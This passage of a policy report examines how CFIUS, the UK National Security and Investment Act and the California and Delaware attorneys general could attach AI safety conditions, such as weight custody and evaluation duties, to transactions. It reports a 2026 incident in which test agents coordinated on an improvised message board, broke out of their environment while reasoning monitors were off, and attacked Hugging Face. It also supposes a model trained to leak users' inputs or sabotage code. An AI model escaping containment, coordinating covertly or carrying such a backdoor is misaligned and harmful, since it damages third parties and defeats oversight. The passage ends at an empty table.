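| Foreign company buys only a copy of the weights | Probably not | No |
| American company buys the developer | No | No |

Commerce could bring weights back into the definition without new legislation, either by restoring the entry or by controlling them as an "emerging and foundational" technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum signed in February 2025, President Trump said the administration would seek to widen that category for CFIUS's purposes and singled out AI as a sensitive field, but Commerce has moved in the opposite direction on weights.

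### What a condition has to answer

In a takeover, CFIUS can consider a model's weights whether or not they count as a critical technology. Under section 721, it may impose or negotiate conditions only to mitigate a national security risk that arises as a result of the deal. The regulation reproduced in the U.S. Treasury's *Risk-based analysis* requires credible evidence of that risk and an assessment of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

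Under CFIUS's definitions, the threat depends on the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. The vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm, and the consequence is what could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that exposure. Suppose a Singaporean group with a Chinese joint venture buys an American frontier developer. The threat might be that the group's partners, or a government with power over them, would want the model and have the skill to use it. The vulnerability would be that the group's engineers could get administrator access to the servers holding the weights. The consequence would be that a hostile actor obtains a copy of the model, removes its safeguards and uses it to run cyberattacks.

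Weight custody fits this analysis closely because the new owner's access creates the risk. The committee already uses most of the terms it would need. Its 2025 agreements included limits on sharing technical information and trade secrets, access for authorised people only, separate computer networks, a requirement to keep facilities in the United States, and a rule that a company could change where it stores data only if the government did not object. Officials could apply each of these to weights with little redrafting. They could also limit onward transfers, since CFIUS's listed concerns include the transfer of technology to third parties unrelated to the buyer.

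An evaluation duty fits CFIUS review if it tests for a risk that arises from the deal. If the developer sells its model to federal agencies, a foreign owner could train the next version to leak what officials type into it or to write subtly faulty code for them. Espionage and sabotage are standard CFIUS concerns, and here the foreign purchase creates the opportunity. A condition requiring independent testers to check each version for hidden behaviour before any agency gets it would address that risk. A requirement to hire experts to try to steal the weights would also address a risk that arises from the deal.

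Requiring tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon is harder to justify, because any such ability would exist before the sale and remain under any owner. The purchase adds to the danger if the buyer might give the model to a hostile government or remove the safeguards against misuse, and CFIUS would need credible evidence of that.

The buyer may instead want to save money by closing the testing team. That is difficult to describe as a threat, because CFIUS's definition refers to intent, and saving money is not an intent to harm the country. Supporters of an evaluation duty can reply that the statute's test for a presidential block does not mention intent and depends only on whether the buyer might take action that threatens security. They can add that CFIUS already obtains promises that a company will keep supplying the government, which protect against an owner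 who leaves a line of business for ordinary commercial reasons. These arguments make a duty aimed at careless owners defensible, but model testing is not among the examples of conditions in the committee's report for 2025, so officials would be imposing a new kind of condition.

A promise to keep following the seller's whole safety framework is the worst fit for CFIUS review, partly because many of the accidents it covers could happen under any owner, as with the EU's screening law. Under section 721, the committee must also consider whether an agreement will be effective and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance, which is difficult for promises that depend so much on the owner's judgement. CFIUS could select the parts that concern foreign access, such as the security standard for unreleased weights or a ban on publishing them.

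The list of factors in section 721 ends with any others that the President or the committee considers appropriate. This lets officials consider an unusual concern when they assess a deal, but any condition they impose must still address a risk that the deal creates.

CFIUS also does not act on concerns that other laws adequately address. California's frontier AI law is unlikely to displace a CFIUS condition because it gives the President no authority to act. A federal law on testing frontier models might displace one, much as the AI Act could in Europe.

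### TikTok and custody of an algorithm

CFIUS has already negotiated over who should control a trained system and the data behind it. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, without filing with CFIUS. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, after ByteDance had merged the app into TikTok. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020. ByteDance sued and kept negotiating for an alternative.

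ByteDance offered a plan that became known as Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary with government-approved directors would control American users' data. Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code, including the code behind its recommendations. The government could order the app shut down in some circumstances. TikTok said it had spent about $2 billion on the plan.

The Biden administration rejected the plan as insufficient. It told the court hearing TikTok's later challenge that it did not trust ByteDance to comply and had no means of checking. The source code was about two billion lines long, and Oracle expected a review to take three years. Model weights would be even harder to review because they are numbers that nobody can read as code. The same objection would apply to a custody condition that lets a distrusted owner handle the weights while outsiders inspect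 them. A condition that denies the owner any access to the weights would be easier to police.

Congress then passed a separate statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of April 2024, which barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. It also ruled out any continuing operational relationship between the two, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and data-sharing agreements. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025. President Trump postponed enforcement several times and in September 2025 declared that a planned joint venture satisfied it.

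The venture started in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the act's 20% limit. Oracle stores the American data, and the venture is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on that data, test it and secure it. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses and reportedly licenses the algorithm to the venture. Some members of Congress questioned whether the license was compatible with the ban on cooperation.

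The forced sale and the limits on ByteDance's role therefore come from the 2024 act. The CFIUS review led to the 2020 order, and the failed negotiation produced much of the venture's design, such as storage with Oracle and a separate American entity. A drafter could borrow that design for model weights. But the act applies only to apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it gives CFIUS no new power to impose the design on other buyers.

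### The golden share in US Steel

The US Steel case shows that a buyer may go to court and accept a national security agreement to complete a deal. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's roughly $14 billion purchase of the company in January 2025. In their *Petition for Review* (2025), Nippon Steel and US Steel accused him and CFIUS of corrupting the review "to serve the President's personal political agenda". No court had ruled on that claim when President Trump ordered a new review in April, and in June he let the deal proceed under a national security agreement. The committee's report for 2025 does not name companies, but it lists one agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025, which matches this case.

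Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028. US Steel also issued the government a "golden share", a single share that carries special rights but no claim on profits. It lets the government appoint a director. The company needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, cut the promised investment, send production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. The government reportedly relied on these rights in September 2025, when US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois.

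Some of these terms have a plausible basis in section 721, under which CFIUS considers whether domestic industry can meet defence needs. The term on the headquarters' location is much harder to connect to national security, but Nippon Steel accepted it anyway. A buyer that badly wants to close a deal might likewise sign a broad safety commitment, even if CFIUS would struggle to justify imposing it.

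A golden share in a frontier developer could require the government's consent before the company moved its weights abroad or weakened its safety framework. This would work for a fixed text or location, because the company would have to go to the government before changing it. It would do little for evaluation, where the more likely failure is that the company tests less thoroughly without changing any policy. The government could also use its consent rights to press for a weaker framework, which is also a risk with merger settlements.

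### A preference for conditions that end

The February 2025 investment policy says mitigation agreements should generally consist of specific steps that companies can complete within a set time, and it criticises perpetual and expensive compliance duties. Weight custody can partly fit this policy. A buyer could move the weights to a separate system, delete the copies held elsewhere and have an auditor confirm both within a few months. The buyer would still have to guard the weights afterwards, but that task changes little from year to year.

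A duty to evaluate models is harder to limit to a fixed period, because each new model needs its own tests. A two-year condition might expire just before the developer released the first model that could do serious harm. Officials could instead tie the duty to a number of releases, or end it when a federal testing law takes effect. Either option would give the company a definite end point and be easier to reconcile with the policy than an open-ended duty.

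It is unclear how firmly CFIUS applies the preference. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) finds that the fall in mitigation agreements is consistent with the policy but attributes part of the fall to the funding gaps. Four months after announcing the policy, the same administration accepted the golden share, which has no general expiry date. The memorandum leaves section 721 unchanged, so a lasting condition is still lawful when the risk is ongoing.

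The policy also promised investors from allied countries a faster route. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported that the government expects to start it in 2027 and to vet frequent investors in advance. Advance vetting is well suited to establishing who an investor is and whom it answers to. Officials would still need time to learn where a particular developer keeps its model weights, and a faster process could give them less time to do so.

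### Developers with security clearances

A developer that does classified work for the Pentagon faces a second check on foreign owners, alongside CFIUS review. When it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, it must tell the agency that oversees its clearance. If the deal would bring foreign ownership, control or influence, the developer must agree on protective measures or risk losing access to classified information.

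The measures depend on how much power the buyer would have. Under a special security agreement, a foreign owner can have a representative on the board, but cleared American directors oversee security and the company keeps the owner away from classified work. A proxy agreement goes further and gives most of the owner's voting rights to cleared American citizens, who run the company largely independently. The owner could not then easily order staff to copy the weights or close the testing team, so a proxy agreement might protect safety practices that aren't written into it.

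The protection lasts only while the company wants classified work. A foreign owner who found the restrictions too burdensome could give up the clearance, and the restrictions would end with it unless CFIUS had imposed separate conditions. In 2019, Congress told the Pentagon to extend ownership checks to unclassified contracts above $5 million, but it exempted most commercial products and services, which could well include access to a standard AI model.

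### Sales between Americans

CFIUS has no jurisdiction when one American company buys another. It therefore cannot review AMD's purchase of World Labs or SpaceX's purchase of the maker of Cursor, unless a foreign investor gains a reviewable stake in the deal. CFIUS could not object if an American buyer kept a developer's weights on poorly protected servers, even if foreign spies were the most likely to benefit.

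Conditions from an earlier foreign takeover also might not survive a later sale. If the Singaporean group sold the developer to an American company, the risk that justified the custody terms would be gone, and CFIUS would ordinarily have no reason to keep the agreement in force. The new owner would then hold the same weights under fewer restrictions.

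## The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review a sale on national security grounds even when both companies are British, because it defines the acquirer as whoever gains control, whatever their nationality. It also covers sales and licences of software, so ministers could examine a transfer of model weights alone, which screening in the United States and the EU would probably miss. Ministers have not yet published an order about a frontier developer, but the Act gives them more room to impose safety conditions than CFIUS has.

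### When a buyer must notify

A buyer must notify the government before closing if the target works in one of 17 listed areas and the buyer's shares or votes would cross 25%, 50% or 75%. The same applies if the buyer would get enough votes to pass or block the company's resolutions. The duty to notify applies whatever the price, according to Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act*.

A buyer that completes a purchase without approval commits an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse, and the purchase is legally void. The minister can validate it afterwards. Companies applied for validation 42 times in the year to March 2026, and according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Investment Screening* (2026), none faced a penalty or prosecution.

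Officials take 11 working days on average to accept a notification. The minister then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment, which lasts another 30 working days. The minister can add 45 more, and the buyer can agree to a further extension. Time spent waiting for information that officials have demanded does not count.

During the assessment, the minister can make an interim order to stop anyone from taking steps that might prejudice the outcome. In an AI deal, such an order could forbid the companies from copying the weights or dismissing the evaluation team before the decision.

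### Three definitions under revision

The schedules to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021) regulations define the listed areas. A company qualifies only if it carries on the listed activity in the UK. A developer with a research laboratory in London could therefore qualify, while one that only sells access to its models from California would not.

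The AI schedule covers companies that research AI, or develop or produce things that use it, for any of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A frontier developer probably qualifies, because its models can recognise objects in images and find flaws in software. But it could argue that a general-purpose model isn't made for any of those purposes.

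The computing hardware schedule covers companies that own or exploit designs for processors, write the low-level code that controls them, or make and package processors and memory chips. The data infrastructure schedule mainly covers companies that store, process or transmit data for listed public authorities. A data centre that holds a private developer's weights and has no public-sector work may fall outside that schedule.

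The government consulted on changes to these definitions in 2025 and published its decisions in March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The draft AI schedule added companies whose work creates or improves AI capabilities, which describes a frontier developer much better than the current wording. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of changes doesn't include one. The government agreed to exclude companies that only use AI in routine business or license it from someone else.

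The draft also covered some testing of AI systems. Respondents suggested limiting this to sensitive work such as safety and security testing of frontier models, and the government agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing bear directly on national security. If the final version covers frontier testing, anyone buying an independent evaluation company in the UK might have to notify the government, which would be useful if the buyer were a developer whose models the company tests.

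Computing hardware will become part of a new semiconductor schedule, which the government has deliberately kept broad. The data infrastructure schedule will cover all data centres run by third parties, as well as some cloud and managed service providers. The government rejected a minimum size for data centres because a small site can be critical and a single buyer could acquire many small sites. In September 2026, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner still described the new regulations as forthcoming.

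### Calling in a sale of weights

The minister can call in a deal that did not require notification if they reasonably suspect that it has created or may create a risk to national security. They must do so within six months of learning of the deal and within five years of it taking place. The power also covers an investor who gains material influence over a company's policy, even with a stake below 25%. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI involved this kind of influence, but the UK's competition authority decided it could not review the partnership.

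The Act also covers assets. Under section 7, these include "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value", such as source code, algorithms, databases, software and trade secrets. Model weights aren't among the listed examples, but they are information with economic value. Under section 9, someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or use it more than before, so a licence is enough even if the developer keeps its own copy.

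The asset must be used in connection with activities in the UK or with supplying goods or services to people there. A model that serves British customers would qualify wherever its weights are stored, but an unreleased model that a developer had trained and used only in California would not.

Read literally, section 9 might cover a business that subscribes to a chatbot, since the subscription gives it a right to use software. The exemption for individuals acting outside their trade, which applies to most assets, doesn't extend to businesses. In practice, such subscriptions escape review because a review requires suspicion of a national security risk. The section doesn't cover theft of model weights, because a thief acquires no right or interest in them.

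No one has to notify the government of a purchase of assets alone, and the purchase is not void without notice. Officials would have to hear of the sale from the companies or find it themselves. Section 6(6) lets the minister make certain asset deals notifiable by regulation, so a rule requiring notice before anyone buys or licenses frontier weights used in the UK would not need a new Act of Parliament. The 2025 consultation did not propose such a rule.

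### What an order can require

The minister can impose conditions on a deal or block it by making a final order. The minister must first be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal has created or would create a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate to deal with that risk. Because the standard of proof applies to the existence of the risk, the minister must believe that the deal probably creates a real risk of a catastrophe, but need not believe that the catastrophe itself is more likely than not.

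An order can require or forbid particular actions, and can appoint someone to carry out or supervise activities. Either power could support custody of model weights or a duty to evaluate models. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and a court that convicts someone may also order them to comply. The Act doesn't limit how long an order can last, but the minister must keep it under review and can change or revoke it.

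Orders under the Act can govern conduct outside the UK only by British nationals and residents, companies formed in the UK, and anyone doing business there. An order could specify how an American buyer with a London office must protect model weights held in Texas, but could not do the same for a foreign fund with no British business.

The minister can also overrule the competition authority on security grounds after clearing a deal or making a final order. If the authority wanted to make two merging developers license their weights to a rival, the minister could direct it not to.

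### The Manchester licence and later orders

In July 2022, the UK government used the Act to block a licence that the University of Manchester had agreed with Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The licence covered SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, camera sensors that process images on the chip, and would have let the company develop, make and sell products based on them. Its *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gave three reasons: the technology had both civilian and military uses, it could help build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten the UK, and the risk would arise when the intellectual property was transferred.

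That reasoning would apply readily to the weights of a model that could help with cyberattacks. The Manchester case did not involve the acquisition of a company, and the university would have kept its technology. But the case involved a Chinese buyer and a concern about military use, so it less strongly supports an order against a British buyer with poor safety practices.

The government has made orders about other asset deals too. An August 2025 order concerned the transfer of tangible and intangible assets from the graphene company Versarien to a planned joint venture with a company from Anhui, China (UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2025)). The list in the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) also includes a purchase of assets from the University of Southampton. No frontier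 developer was named on the list as updated in April 2026.

Chip companies appear more often. In November 2022, the government ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a factory in Wales. The government made a final order in June 2025 on Delin Ventures' purchase of more shares in the chip designer Agile Analog (UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025)), and another in May 2026 on Haylo Labs' takeover of Plessey Semiconductors (UK government's *Acquisition of Plessey Semiconductors Limited by Haylo Labs Limited* (2026)).

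The longest-running chip case concerns Future Technology Devices International (FTDI). In December 2021, a British company backed by Chinese state-affiliated investors bought 80.2% of it. The government called in the deal for review almost two years later and ordered the owner to sell its stake in November 2024. The government feared that chip technology would go to China and that the owner could use FTDI to disrupt critical infrastructure, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government’s FDI Decisions*.

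A new buyer, Willow Vision, won approval in July 2026. The UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) set conditions on payments, communications between the parties, and FTDI's activities after the sale. The stated risk was that someone might exploit FTDI's past ownership. The order binds the seller as well as the buyer and FTDI. In a sale of model weights, a similar order could require a seller that no longer needed the model to delete its copy or keep it secure.

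The notice gives no more detail about the conditions. The Act lets ministers leave out anything that would harm commercial interests or national security, so an order could contain an evaluation duty that the public never saw. White & Case's *UK FDI* lists typical conditions from the latest year: security rules for information, buildings and staff; requirements on governance and data protection; and a duty to notify the government before taking certain actions. Katten also lists limits on transferring intellectual property or data. Officials who wanted to control copies of a model could therefore reuse conditions from existing orders, but neither firm's list includes testing a product for dangerous capabilities.

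### How often ministers intervene

The government received a record 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) divides these into 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 applications to validate completed deals. The other figures in the table come from the law firm Bristows and from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026).

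| Year to the end of March | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notified deals reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Cleared after a call-in | 35 | 44 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Withdrawn after a call-in | 5 | 4 |

The government called in 60 deals during the latest year, including six that nobody had notified and that officials had found by watching the market. Of the nine final orders, eight imposed conditions and one blocked a transfer of sensitive technology. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, ministers had blocked eight deals in total by September 2026.

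The law firm Mills & Reeve reports that buyers associated with the UK accounted for 52% of call-ins and five of the nine final orders. Some of these buyers may be foreign-backed British companies, like FTDI's former owner, so the figures don't measure how often ministers worry about a purely domestic buyer. Chinese investors were linked to 30% of call-ins but only a small fraction of notifications.

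### How far national security stretches

The Act does not define national security. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), a deportation case, the House of Lords held that what serves national security is a matter of judgement and policy for ministers, and that a threat to the country need not be direct. A minister could probably treat a dangerous AI model as a national security matter. It would be harder to show that the risk arises from the deal.

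In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could advance faster than humans' ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Suppose a British investment fund wants to buy a London developer and let the developer's models run its servers without human checks. The fund means no harm, so the purchase would be hard to classify as a threat under CFIUS's definition, but the British test doesn't mention intent. If the seller had kept humans in charge, the minister could say that the purchase created the risk.

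Whether criminal misuse counts as a national security risk would depend on its scale. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped someone attack the computer systems of Britain's work and pensions ministry, and an attack like that on a public service is easy to connect with national security. Fraud against individual customers would ordinarily be a matter for the police. The minister would have the clearest case if the buyer planned to publish the weights or remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers.

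The connection is less direct when a buyer stops evaluating its models, because testing only reveals what a model can do. The minister would have to argue that without the tests, the company would release dangerous models it would otherwise have held back. Past test results would support that argument, especially if the seller had delayed a release because of them. The buyer could answer that the seller might have cut the tests anyway.

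Conditions must also be proportionate. An order to test each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, and to report the results to the government before release, would be fairly narrow and would resemble existing conditions that require companies to notify the government before acting. An order to follow the seller's whole safety framework would be more vulnerable to challenge, as it would be under EU or American screening. The buyer could also object that its competitors had no such duty. The minister could reply that the competitors' ownership hadn't changed, which is a good legal answer, but otherwise similar developers would then face different rules.

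Ministers must consider their published statement on the call-in power, although it doesn't limit that power. The statement sets out three factors: what the target does and how someone could misuse it, who the buyer is, and how much control the buyer would gain. Ministers expect to call in asset deals much less often than purchases of companies. In the 2026 consultation response, they promised not to hinder the "vast majority" of investment, which they consider harmless.

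Ministers have sounded more forceful about AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister promised in October 2026 to "use every power at our disposal" to protect the public and to legislate where necessary. This broad promise could include investment screening, but it doesn't commit ministers to using the Act in this way.

A company can ask the High Court to review an order as unlawful, irrational, procedurally unfair or in breach of the company's human rights. According to CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*, the first two challenges failed. One came from the Russian-linked investor LetterOne, which had to sell a broadband company. The other came from FTDI's former owner, which argued that the government had called in the deal too late, imposed a disproportionate remedy and given inadequate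 reasons. These cases suggest that judges will give ministers considerable latitude, but both involved owners with links to states that Britain regards as threats. A British buyer challenging an evaluation duty would have a stronger argument that the order was disproportionate.

### What the AI Security Institute could contribute

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, tests frontier models for the government and has more than a hundred technical experts. The Act predates the institute and gives it no formal part in a review. But the institute could advise the minister on how dangerous a model is, whether the buyer's security would protect the weights, and which tests an order should require. It could also check compliance afterwards, because an order can appoint someone to supervise the company's activities.

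The Act could give officials evidence that the institute cannot demand. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Under sections 19 and 20 of the Act, the minister can demand information and call witnesses, as long as the demand is proportionate and relates to the minister's functions under the Act. Officials could use these powers to obtain past test results and security records, then ask the institute to interpret them. It would be harder to demand a copy of the model, because the power is to obtain information and the company would object that handing over the weights created a new risk of theft.

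The institute and the screening officials now work in different departments. In July 2026, the new government moved the Investment Security Unit, which handles reviews under the Act, from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows the institute moving into the Cabinet Office at the same time. Officials can still consult each other, but they have 30 working days for the first decision, so they would need to agree on a procedure before a frontier AI deal arrived.

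The institute's advice would also have limits. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no one has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The minister could require a buyer to test the model, but a good result would not prove that the model was safe.

Taking part in reviews could also reduce the institute's current access. A developer that expects to sell itself may share less if officials could use a bad test result to attach conditions to the sale. The institute could promise to keep its voluntary research separate from deal reviews, but then the minister would not see the results most likely to show what a new owner might stop checking.

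## The attorneys general's safety conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted their terms, which included safety promises. This is the clearest case so far of a transaction review producing frontier AI safety obligations. However, the attorneys general relied on charity law, which covers almost no other leading developer. Their terms also specify who makes safety decisions at OpenAI, but not most of what those people must do.

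### Why two states had a say

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had thought a public charity would best serve their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI later added a for-profit business, controlled by the charity, to raise money from investors.

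A charity's directors may use its assets only for its stated purpose. If they misuse those assets, the people the charity is meant to help are usually too scattered to sue, so state attorneys general act on those people's behalf. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's law on supervising charities also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, which gave Bonta authority over a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco.

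In 2024, OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, arguing that it had to restructure to raise enough capital. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The Foundation kept about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's stake, along with "Class N" shares that let it appoint the directors.

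CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits that wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity. Their precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after moving its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. An independent charity that held only money or shares would have had no say over OpenAI's models, so the safety conditions depended on the attorneys general's choice to keep the nonprofit in control.

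They also had plenty of time. Jennings spent a year on her review and Bonta about a year and a half, whereas American merger agencies usually have 30 days to decide whether to investigate a deal further.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), dated 27 October, is an agreement between Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI's nonprofit. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made promises in return.

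Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it also applies to future directors. It protects a board that delays a profitable model from the complaint that it neglected its shareholders. It is harder to use against a board that releases a model too soon, because directors can nearly always argue that the release serves the mission, for instance by spreading the benefits of AI sooner.

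Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. The company must sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and Bonta receives a copy. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see its board papers. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

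Under paragraph 11, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the "applicable risk thresholds" would permit it. Of all the terms, this one protects most against a weakened safety framework, because the committee could still stop a model if OpenAI loosened its thresholds.

The committee might need its own experts to use that power well. Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could presumably ask for its own team of model testers under this paragraph.

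Several paragraphs keep the attorney general informed. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available to do so twice a year (paragraph 18).

Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, such as a sale, a change in the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Paragraph 20 lets Bonta hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the nonprofit their reasonable costs. A notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the material facts, so his office can delay the start of the 21 days by insisting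 on a complete account. An expert hired under paragraph 20 could assess a buyer's plans for the model weights, but the paragraph doesn't provide for routine checks between transactions.

Jennings recorded her terms in a separate Statement of No Objection. They give the committee the same safety powers and place the same restriction on what directors may consider, but they omit OpenAI's promises to California about where it keeps its headquarters. Delaware's involvement mainly adds a second official who can act if California's attorney general will not. Delaware law also governs the company's charter and the duties of both boards.

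### What the conditions leave out

The memorandum has no rule on custody of model weights. The committee oversees security and could set one, but nothing requires it to. Paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval for a sale of the company's material assets, which would probably include the weights of its best model. The notice rule in paragraph 19 doesn't mention asset sales, so the nonprofit could approve a sale of weights without telling Bonta, unless the sale also changed who controlled the company. If the company licensed a copy of the weights and kept the original, it could argue that this wasn't a sale and didn't need the nonprofit's approval.

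The memorandum also names no evaluations and sets no danger thresholds. OpenAI sets its own in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which the memorandum doesn't require it to keep. In May 2026, without breaching the memorandum, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who had criticised the restructuring, calls the new framework weaker. For example, it makes outside testing optional and largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. The older framework is still in force, but SB 53's penalties apply only to breaches of the new one.

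The conditions don't specify penalties for violations, but the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes and could presumably order OpenAI to comply. Bonta's promise not to challenge the restructuring depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could still bring a challenge, but a court would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into the new company.

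Attorney General Bonta has a right to advance notice of a sale of OpenAI, but he cannot veto it. The nonprofit's board makes the decision. If Bonta objected to the buyer, he would have about three weeks to persuade the board or go to court under general charity law.

If the sale went ahead, many of the conditions might not last. The nonprofit's rights to appoint directors and approve major decisions last only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board may give those up. The memorandum applies "only to the Parties" and has no clause that binds a buyer. A new owner with enough votes could remove the mission-only rule from the company's charter. The committee's approval right might last longer, since it comes from a contract with the company, but that depends on the contract's terms, which OpenAI hasn't published. Bonta would therefore have to negotiate new conditions with the buyer during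 the notice period.

Those involved describe the result more favourably. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets as intended and that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings said the concessions required "primacy for safety and security". OpenAI called its new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That may well be true, since few rivals have an outside body that can stop a release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal gave the safety committee a "pretty active role" but that much would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

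### Two delays and a break-in

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. The conditions therefore preserved a power that works at least sometimes. But the committee could already halt releases before the restructuring, and Kolter gave few details of when or why it had requested the delays, so the conditions may not have caused either one.

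A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and press coverage, the models' agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

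The committee's strongest power is to halt a release, but the harm in this incident came from testing models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees development, including testing, so it could have demanded better isolation if it had known about the earlier warnings. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

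The mission-only rule might not have helped either, because it applies only to directors and committee members, and it was staff who decided in June that the tests could continue. If nobody took that decision to the board, the rule never applied to it, however much commercial pressure the staff felt. A condition like this depends on staff reporting problems to the board in time.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how far the episode reflects problems particular to OpenAI. A company spokesperson said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Not For Private Gain accepts that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, but thinks OpenAI's incident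 was avoidable and arguably the most serious. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain examined each condition in September 2026. The table shows its findings on the terms most relevant to safety.

| Term (paragraph) | Verdict | Reason given by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|
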